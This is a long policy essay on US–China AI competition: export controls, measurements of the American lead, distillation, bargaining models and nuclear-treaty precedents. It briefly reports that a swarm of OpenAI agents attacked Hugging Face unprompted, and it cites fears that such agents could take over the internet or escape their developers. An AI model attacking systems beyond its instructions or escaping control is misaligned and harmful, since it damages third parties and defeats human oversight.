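# What a durable US lead in AI is supposed to achieve: a deal with China, a coalition of democracies, or lasting dominance

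## What is meant by a lead in AI, and what is it supposed to be for?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced computer chips used to build and run AI systems. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make these chips. These export controls are meant to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI. The American lead is the gap between the best American systems and the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months. Advocates of strict controls expect more from this lead than from an ordinary technological advantage because AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so a country that is ahead may pull further ahead. They agree less on what to do with it. Some hope to use it as leverage for an agreement with China, some want a coalition of democracies to hold it and share the benefits, and some want lasting American dominance.

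AI here means models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, found that every model at the very front from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The Chinese developers closest to the frontier are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba. Most of them publish at least some of their models as "open weights", files that anyone can download and run. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed and sell access.

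Compute means the chips and processing power that developers need to train models and serve customers. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons why China has trouble making its own. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, which it may not sell to China, and Chinese factories cannot produce enough of the very fast memory that AI chips require. According to the same article, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies narrow the gap by buying American chips where the rules allow it, by smuggling them, and above all by renting time on American chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on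 such rentals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that even with rented chips included, the top American developers have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

Developers can also catch up without more chips through distillation. They put millions of questions to a stronger model, record the answers, and train their own model to imitate them. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive,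 malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

### How far ahead the United States is

To express a lead in months, an evaluator gives many models the same tests, combines the results into a single score, and finds when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lead of six months. On cyber tasks, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lead of four months.

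So it matters what an estimate covers. Epoch AI, counting models of every kind, finds that American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, using data through December 2025. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. In December ChinaTalk settled on six to seven months, but its author would add about two more because Epoch AI dates models by public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

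There are also lower estimates, but the best-known ones compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, put the gap at 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Because most of the strongest open models are Chinese, both figures give some indication of the American lead, but they leave out closed Chinese models and cover a different period from Epoch AI's seven-month average.

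On cyber tasks alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no figure in months, but the gap looks large. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that the lead could reach nine months, but that is a projection, and the six-to-seven-month figure it quotes for "intelligence" in general looks like Barry's figure for cyber.

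Reports of near parity rest on percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar result from Bloomberg Intelligence, with scores of 81.1 against 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Yet by late November, the best Chinese model had 47 points on the firm Artificial Analysis's index, and the best American model had 65. All of these results can be correct. When a test is easy enough for every strong model to score above 90, it is no longer useful for comparing them. CAISI's own results show this effect. On a set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, which left both little room to improve. On an unpublished test of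 rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

Even the size of the lead in months is uncertain. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. An American model had reached the bottom of that range by January 2025, and Grok 4 passed the top of it in July. DeepSeek was therefore anywhere from five months to ten or more months behind, depending on its true score. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". A reasonable working figure for the end of 2026 is six to eight months, based on public release dates, plus perhaps a couple more for what American companies have not released.

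### Why a lead might grow by itself

A lead of that size gives China's rivals little time to use it. The case for strict controls therefore relies on the expectation that the lead will compound, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) states the reasoning briefly.

A lead in AI starts with chips, because researchers find better ways of training models largely by trial: they change something, train a model, and see whether it improved. A company with more chips can run more of these experiments and find more improvements. Each improvement then lets the same chips produce a better model. Better models take over part of the research, writing the code and running the experiments that lead to their successors. The company that was ahead therefore has better research tools, finishes the next round sooner, and starts the round after that with a larger advantage. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute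 leads to an advantage in algorithms, and then to a durable lead.

A simple formula estimates the lead that chips should produce before any of this feedback sets in, provided that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last step took. Let R be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let G be the factor by which effective compute (chips together with gains in efficiency) grows each year on both sides. China then reaches today's American level after log R / log G years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a ratio of 16 should give a lead of about 13 months, which implies a G of about 13. It also estimates, from evidence that ChinaTalk calls scarce, that distillation removes about six and a half months of that lead. Halving the lead is equivalent to taking the square root of the ratio, which reduces it from 16 to 4. This is why 80,000 Hours says that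 distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

While R and G stay the same on both sides, a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead now and a 13-month lead in 2030. The lead grows only if the ratio of compute keeps widening or if American research speeds up more than Chinese research does. Anthropic expects both. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it expects AI assistance to speed up American research more than Chinese research. But if the speed-up reaches both countries, the lead in months shrinks. Doubling the pace on both sides would cut 13 months to six and a half, although each month would contain twice as much progress.

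The measured lead has not compounded so far. It averaged seven months up to the end of 2025, and measurements for all models in 2026 range from six to eight. Advocates say that distillation and rented chips have eroded the lead as fast as it formed. A ChinaTalk writer thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American advances. Scarcity has taught Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips, as some analysts reply, but American companies can copy what the Chinese publish, and there is no obvious reason why the side that runs fewer experiments should make more discoveries.

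The end of 2026 offers a first test of the advocates' answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their defences against distillation, overseas rental has become harder, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases. But if the lead widens from seven months to 13, it will only reach the length the formula gives without any feedback. A lead that kept widening after the leaks were closed would be evidence of compounding.

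### From a fixed margin to the largest possible one

Under what officials called a "sliding scale", the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. On 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned this approach on behalf of the Biden administration. He argued that some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, are so fundamental to everything else that a relative advantage no longer suffices, and that in these the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also pointed to the sanctions on Russia as a sign that export controls could be more than preventive and could, over time, wear down an adversary's capabilities.

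Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department issued rules to match. Companies now needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips, or to sell Chinese factories the equipment to make their own advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to give those factories any help.

Sullivan was talking about chips, but the same phrase now appears in arguments about AI models, where it serves a new purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they can pace, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him and describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer. It is hard to see how they could, because no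 measurement will show that a lead is as large as possible or that it is time to use it for pacing, whereas an official can check whether the country is two generations ahead.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, put the American lead at "at least several months" and held that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The formula above suggests that this is ambitious. A sixteenfold advantage in compute with no distillation would give a lead of 13 months, just above the bottom of the range. According to the study that Anthropic cites, tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute, which would give a lead of 11 months, though the two ratios don't count quite the same things. Reaching 24 months would take a ratio of about 170, or the feedback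 that nobody has yet measured.

To achieve this, Anthropic asks policymakers to enforce chip controls more strictly and close loopholes, covering smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It also wants them to deter distillation, partly by clarifying in law that it is illegal, and to promote exports of American AI so that other countries build on American chips and models before Chinese ones become established.

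In the scenario where the loopholes are closed, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 "and the lead is growing". China gets the equivalent of that year's best American models in 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by a few months. China puts them to use in its economy and armed forces faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba supply cheap AI to much of the poorer world. In model quality alone, this second scenario closely resembles the present. Anthropic leaves out mixed cases, such as a seven-month lead with which democracies manage well enough, or a 24-month lead that its holders use badly. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, complains of an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence. That is harsh, since the paper does answer some objections, such as the worry that controls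 spur China to make its own chips. But because the two scenarios differ in almost everything, they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the lead.

Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the talk of locking something in. If the contest has no end, the United States would have to defend whatever lead it had won by 2028 in every year after that, and the paper gives no date or event at which the effort could stop.

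The favourable scenario includes all three of the outcomes that advocates invoke. The United States bargains from strength, with "significant leverage" to make Beijing cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. More countries align with America and help set the rules for AI, which is close to the entente, or coalition of democracies, that Amodei had proposed earlier. The lead itself is "commanding and expanding", close to the unipolar world he had written about in January 2025. In Anthropic's account, the lead attracts allies, the allies enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger market adds to the lead and brings leverage over Beijing.

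The three goals are hard to combine. A deal with China requires Washington to give something up, and it has little to offer if its lead must keep growing. A coalition whose members have a real say may use the lead in ways that Washington would not. The goals also require the lead to last for very different lengths of time. A 12-month lead might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would not amount to lasting dominance if China caught up in the thirteenth month. To tell which outcome someone has in mind, it helps to ask what China ends up with, how long the lead must last, and who decides how the power is used.

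| Outcome | What does China end up with? | How long must the lead last? | Who decides how the power is used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | What it can negotiate, under limits that bind both sides | Until both governments sign, and afterwards for as long as the deal depends on American leverage | Washington and Beijing, within the terms of the deal |
| Coalition of democracies | Entry on the members' terms, or a place outside | Until the coalition's rules and markets can hold without it | The member governments, if Washington really shares control |
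| Lasting American dominance | What Washington allows | Indefinitely | Washington, or the companies that own the models |

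## How is a lead supposed to win an agreement with China?

The best-known plan for turning a lead into an agreement comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that in a tight race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, each side will abandon caution for fear that the other will get there first. He doesn't expect a treaty to hold in such a race either, because a government that broke it could be decisively ahead within months. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead first, and to offer China a deal once everyone can see they will win.

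Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept common safety standards and join a nonproliferation regime, a set of rules to stop the most dangerous forms of the technology from spreading. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it would have no better option, and he wants the offer to reach Beijing before it tries a last-ditch attack on the American effort. He spends only a few sentences on the deal and doesn't say how capable an AI China could keep, who would inspect its data centres, or what China could do if a later American president broke the promise. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, replied for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better than confronting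 it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would start talking sooner and ask for less at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he sets out three steps for slowing AI down. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This last step has four levels:

1. The two countries ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons.
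2. They require developers to test powerful models before release, both for dangerous abilities and for alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.
3. They agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds the next generation of AI.
4. They pause AI development altogether.

The Indian Express reported that Amodei considers the fourth level unlikely because neither side could easily check that the other had stopped. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), quotes him as saying that even a speed limit would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep going. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, but he still wanted Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

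According to The Indian Express, Amodei argues that if the United States widens its lead over the next three to five years, both sides will find it easier to negotiate limits later. But in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to, and Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, the danger will come years before the negotiating leverage. The first two levels needn't wait for that leverage, since neither requires China to slow down and Beijing has its own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists.

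Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, would stop at about that point. He proposed a "competition floor" in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* in May 2026, after meeting Communist Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI labs. The United States would compete as hard as it can above that floor and tighten its export controls. The two governments would coordinate below it on only two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes human control.

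Beall thinks that the first American–Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it has some now. But the chip controls were already 19 months old by then. Another change came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model that could find unpatched flaws in every major operating system. Beall writes that this "made the stakes real". His Chinese contacts first complained about export controls, then asked to talk about managing risk. American pressure, fear of the technology, or both may have prompted that request.

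In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, published in October 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will refuse any pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore think Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The United States would refrain from throttling China, and China would agree to slow its AI development along with America. Such a deal would have to leave China some chance of catching up, so Washington would also have to give up the prospect of a permanent lead.

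### The bargain in numbers

Whether a lead makes any of these deals more likely is a question about bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon supplied the standard tool for analyzing it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why states fight at all. War destroys lives and property, so for any likely outcome of a war, there should be a settlement that divides the stakes in about the same way without the destruction and leaves both sides better off. If states fight anyway, something must have stopped them from finding that settlement or trusting it. A race to build AI has the same structure, because both sides lose something by racing that they would keep under a deal.

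Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 and that racing reduces each side's payoff by 10. If the United States has a 0.6 probability of winning, racing is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to Washington and 40 − 10 = 30 to Beijing. Washington will accept any deal that gives it at least 50, and Beijing will accept any deal that leaves it at least 30, so both would accept an American share anywhere from 50 to 70. If the US lead grows until its probability of winning is 0.9, racing is worth 80 to Washington and nothing to Beijing, and the range of possible deals becomes 80 to 100.

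Both ranges are 20 wide, because the width is the sum of what the two sides save by not racing. A larger lead gets the United States better terms but doesn't widen the range of deals both sides would accept. Aschenbrenner is right that China will settle for very little if it expects to lose. But a United States with a large enough lead to get such terms also has less reason to settle, because it expects to get 80 without a deal.

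A danger that both sides fear, by contrast, widens the range of deals they would both accept. Suppose both governments believe the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them both with nothing. At the original odds of 0.6, racing is now worth only 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 38 to Washington and 0.8 × 40 − 10 = 22 to Beijing. The range runs from 38 to 78, twice as wide as before. If only Washington believes in the disaster, the range runs from 38 to 70, and it is wider than before only because Washington would accept less. An American government that hopes to bargain over safety therefore has good reason to persuade Beijing that the danger is real.

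| Illustrative case | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | US shares that both prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins with probability 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| US wins with probability 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |
| Probability 0.6, both fear a one-in-five chance of disaster | 38 | 22 | 38 to 78 |
| Probability 0.6, only the US fears it | 38 | 30 | 38 to 70 |
| Probability 0.6, a trade conflict costs China 15 more and the US 5 more | 45 | 15 | 45 to 85 |

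A more elaborate model supports the same conclusion. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute about a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four situations, the leader would pause, but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. Sinha believes that Amodei's essay assumes this situation and tries to deal with it through export controls. In the model, however, cutting the laggard's supply of chips doesn't end the situation. It ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. Sinha complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

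The preprint also finds that agreement becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows. Sinha applies this finding to President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that "Nothing else would matter" if China led. Fearon's arithmetic helps explain why. If the prize were worth 1,000 and each side still lost 10 by racing, the range of deals would still be 20 wide, but only 2% of the stakes. The two governments would have to agree almost exactly on each side's chance of winning.

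Washington and Beijing may not agree even roughly on the odds. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 0.9, it will want at least 80 of the original 100. If Beijing puts the American chance at 0.6, it will concede at most 70, and no deal is possible. This gives Aschenbrenner a good reason to want an unmistakable lead, but the size of today's lead is disputed. The government's evaluators at CAISI measured it at six to eight months in 2026, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives roughly two to three. With American estimates this far apart, Chinese officials can easily pick one they like.

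Fearon thought that states often fail to settle such disagreements because each knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reasons to misstate it. American companies could show Chinese officials their unreleased models to prove how far ahead they are, but Chinese developers would also learn from a convincing demonstration what to imitate, and Chinese security services would learn what to defend against. Fear of a common disaster would help here too. With a one-in-five chance of disaster, Washington will settle for 62 if it expects to win with a probability of 0.9, and Beijing will concede as much as 78 if it puts the American chance at 0.6, so they can still make a deal although they disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

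### Whether the United States could threaten to throttle China

A threat of throttling can work in two ways, depending on what the United States would cut off. Cutting off more chips, or rented access to them, mainly lowers China's chance of winning, which moves the range of deals in America's favour without widening it. Restricting ordinary trade mainly makes it more expensive for China to keep racing. In the last row of the table, a trade conflict costs China another 15 and the United States another 5, and the range becomes twice as wide. On these numbers, Goldstein and Salib have found leverage that a lead alone doesn't provide, as long as Beijing believes Washington would carry out the threat.

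China has a lot to lose from restrictions on trade. McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that the United States depends less on the Chinese economy than China depends on the world economy, and that Xi Jinping needs foreign trade and investment to keep growth going. But he also estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the US economy more than a trillion dollars in sales over ten years. He thinks few developing countries would join such a break, because they rely on Chinese goods and investment. The United States could threaten much milder trade restrictions, but the milder they are, the less China would lose by continuing to race.

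Recent experience gives Beijing some reason to doubt that Washington will follow through on its threats. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump's trade war in 2025 provoked massive and effective Chinese retaliation, and he backed down. When his administration tightened its chip rules in November 2026, GZERO Media judged that it had designed them to avoid antagonising China too much. Beijing has also learned to apply pressure more selectively. In Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, Evan Medeiros, who handled Asia policy in the Obama White House, discusses why China has repeatedly targeted supplies that matter to American national security instead of trying to damage the American economy as a whole.

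Retaliation of this kind would hurt the United States as well as China. In theory, that further widens the range of deals both would accept, this time in China's favour. If each side lost another 15 in a trade conflict, the United States would settle for as little as 35. In practice, the governments might fight the trade war first to find out which of them gives in. Further chip restrictions are a more believable threat, because Washington already has some in place and has been adding to them. It could also offer to relax them if it no longer insisted on the largest possible lead.

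Some of what the two countries want is hard to divide. They can share medicines, trade and access to models in any proportion, but they can't both be first. Fearon called such goods indivisible and thought states could usually solve the problem by compensating the loser with something else. Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will refuse to be permanently second implies that no compensation would be enough. They may be overstating this, because governments have accepted unequal treaties when the compensation was good. But Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference would not impress a Chinese government that believes it can already prevent interference.

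### Why neither side would trust the other's promise

A deal that both governments now prefer can still fail if one of them expects the other to abandon it later. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and it is most severe when power is shifting. In the illustration, suppose the United States has a 0.6 probability of winning a race, and the two sides agree that it gets 60 and China gets 40, which is more than the 30 China expects from racing. But the export controls stay in force under the deal, American companies keep adding chips faster than Chinese ones, and after two years the United States would win a renewed race with a probability of 0.9. Racing is now worth 80 to Washington, which will demand at least that much to stay in the deal. China's share then falls from 40 to 20 or less. A Chinese government that foresees this may decide to race now, while racing is still worth 30.

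A compounding lead is therefore a poor basis for a promise. If the lead keeps growing, the United States needs Chinese consent less every year, and China has less power to enforce the deal. Aschenbrenner's version is the extreme case. He wants to make the offer when American victory is certain, at which point Washington would be free to promise non-interference and then break that promise. The terms that would get China to negotiate soonest are also the ones Beijing has the least reason to believe. China might sign anyway if it had no alternative, but it would keep looking for one.

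Chinese commentators are already suspicious of American proposals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". In June, when Anthropic suggested slowing or pausing AI development, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before. Beall met a related doubt in Beijing when he mentioned to a Chinese counterpart that the Americans and the Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

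American politics gives Beijing reasons to doubt the promise. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after agreeing to it, because a new president disliked it. Amodei's plan also lacks the president's support, since Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, according to Alberto. But *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. A promise to slow down is more credible when the country's own voters want a slowdown, although Beijing might then offer nothing in return and wait for those voters to get their way.

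Washington could make its promise more believable by stopping the shift in power that causes the problem. The deal might set a fixed ratio of American to Chinese compute, for example, or allow China more chips for each year it keeps the terms. Either would require Amodei to drop his condition that export controls stay as they are. China's ability to retaliate would also help, because Washington has a reason beyond goodwill to keep its word if Beijing can still cut off supplies that the American armed forces need. China's retaliation in 2025 may therefore have made an American promise more believable, even though it weakened the American threat.

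The United States would have trouble telling whether China was keeping the agreement. Amodei offers SALT, the American–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, as a model for his speed limit. Sinha objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI is improving itself. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. The blogger at A Plebe's Site adds that careful developers work on networks cut off from the outside world to keep their AI from escaping, and that this isolation also prevents inspectors from seeing what the developers are doing.

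A cap on compute would be easier to check than a cap on speed, because large data centres are hard to hide, which makes chips easier to count. A country could still keep to the cap and make faster progress by improving its algorithms. Amodei concedes, as Sinha notes, that limits on inputs may be "gameable". Someone has to go inside a data centre to check what happens there. Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which he regards as the key to verifying any commitment to pace. American companies have begun to admit evaluators from American organisations. It would be much harder for them to admit evaluators whom Beijing trusts, or for Alibaba to admit evaluators whom Washington trusts, because anyone who sees enough to confirm that a company has slowed down will probably see enough to learn how its models work.

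In June, Anthropic cited the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under the 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched the destruction of an entire class of weapons. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly building a forbidden missile. Washington and Moscow had far more practice at inspecting each other than Washington and Beijing do, and missiles are bulky and therefore harder to hide. An AI agreement would be an extremely complex form of arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, because well-resourced labs in several countries would all have to take part.

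A lead does help the United States guard against Chinese cheating. Suppose that both countries agree to halve their pace, and China secretly carries on at full speed. Every month it gains half a month on the United States. With a seven-month lead, inspectors would have 14 months to catch the cheating before China drew level. With a 24-month lead, they would have four years. A country therefore needs a large lead to accept patchy inspections. This is the best reason for building a lead before negotiating, and it is consistent with Amodei's view, discussed in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), that democracies can safely slow down only by the amount of their lead. But a longer American lead also makes Beijing more worried about American cheating. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window.

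### The American offer of 1946

The United States once tried to bargain from a greater lead than any it has had in AI. On 14 June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up under a plan presented by Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from the uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The authority could have violators punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge.

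Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, which meant the United States would destroy its own, and then work out the controls. He refused to give up the veto. At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

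Much of the dispute was over who should go first. Going first would have required Stalin to open Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while America still had its bombs, and then trust it to destroy them, while Truman would have had to destroy the bombs and then trust a closed country to admit inspectors. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government.

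The atomic monopoly also gave Washington less leverage than one might expect. In mid-1946 the United States probably had fewer than a dozen bombs. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build one, and his scientists had detailed designs from spies in the American project. He expected to catch up, so he had little reason to accept terms that would stop him. The Americans overestimated their lead. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for it. The Asia Society paper cites the four-year monopoly as evidence that rivals can and will replicate a decisive technology.

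One refusal doesn't prove that bargaining from strength must fail. Baruch had made an earlier draft harsher by adding the punishments and removing the veto over them, and some historians suspect that a milder offer would at least have kept negotiations going longer. Stalin would probably have refused that offer too, since it also required him not to build a bomb.

The comparison with AI is inexact in several ways, and some of the differences favour the United States. The Soviet Union could mine its own uranium and build its own reactors, whereas China still depends on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. America traded little with the Soviet Union, so Truman had little to offer or to threaten with, but American and Chinese companies still depend on each other. AI systems might also escape the control of the people who build them, which an atomic bomb cannot do. If they can, a Chinese government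 has reason to fear its own programme as well as the American one, and this kind of danger widened the range of deals in the illustration.

Other differences make a deal harder. In 1946 everyone knew that only the United States had the bomb, and Hiroshima had shown what it could do. The United States has no monopoly on AI today, and nobody agrees on how far ahead it is. It is too late to keep China from acquiring capable AI, so any agreement would have to limit systems that Chinese companies already have or will have within months. Inspectors also can't seal off an AI model the way they can a uranium mine, because someone can copy the model onto a few hard drives.

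Later nuclear agreements are a more encouraging precedent for reaching a deal while one side is ahead. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, the Americans had roughly seven times as many warheads as the Soviets. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments ten months earlier. The treaty also largely avoided the problem of verification, because it banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not tests underground, which they often couldn't. It didn't limit the size of anyone's arsenal, so the Soviet Union didn't have to accept being behind. Limits on the missiles themselves came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons wouldn't require China to accept being behind either, so it looks more promising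 than a speed limit on AI development, though inspectors would struggle to detect violations of either.

The most recent rival to accept second place in writing was Japan, at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. The United States could have outbuilt any other navy, and Japan knew it. Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five tons that America and Britain each had. In return, the United States scrapped ships it had or was building, and both it and Britain promised not to add fortifications at their bases in much of the western Pacific. Each side could count the other's battleships, so cheating was difficult. But Japanese naval officers increasingly resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, after 14 years.

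## What has the United States obtained from China so far by controlling chips?

Since November 2024, American and Chinese leaders have made several agreements involving AI or chips, which give some evidence on whether a lead in AI wins concessions. In the agreements about the dangers of AI, neither government is known to have made a major concession. Washington has traded away some of its export controls for rare earths, lower trade tensions or money, but never for limits on Chinese AI.

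### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and in May a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The statement set up no inspections and banned no weapons, so both sides gave up very little.

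Biden offered nothing on chips in return. On 2 December, 16 days later, his administration restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted about 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

The chip controls may have made Xi more willing to talk, but there is little evidence that they did. In July 2024, 21 months after the controls began, China broke off nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The simpler explanation for Xi's willingness to talk is that both governments feared a faulty machine could start a nuclear war.

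### Chips for magnets

In 2025 the Trump administration started to use chip controls as a bargaining tool, largely because China had found an effective export control of its own. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets in car motors, missiles and fighter jets. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets.

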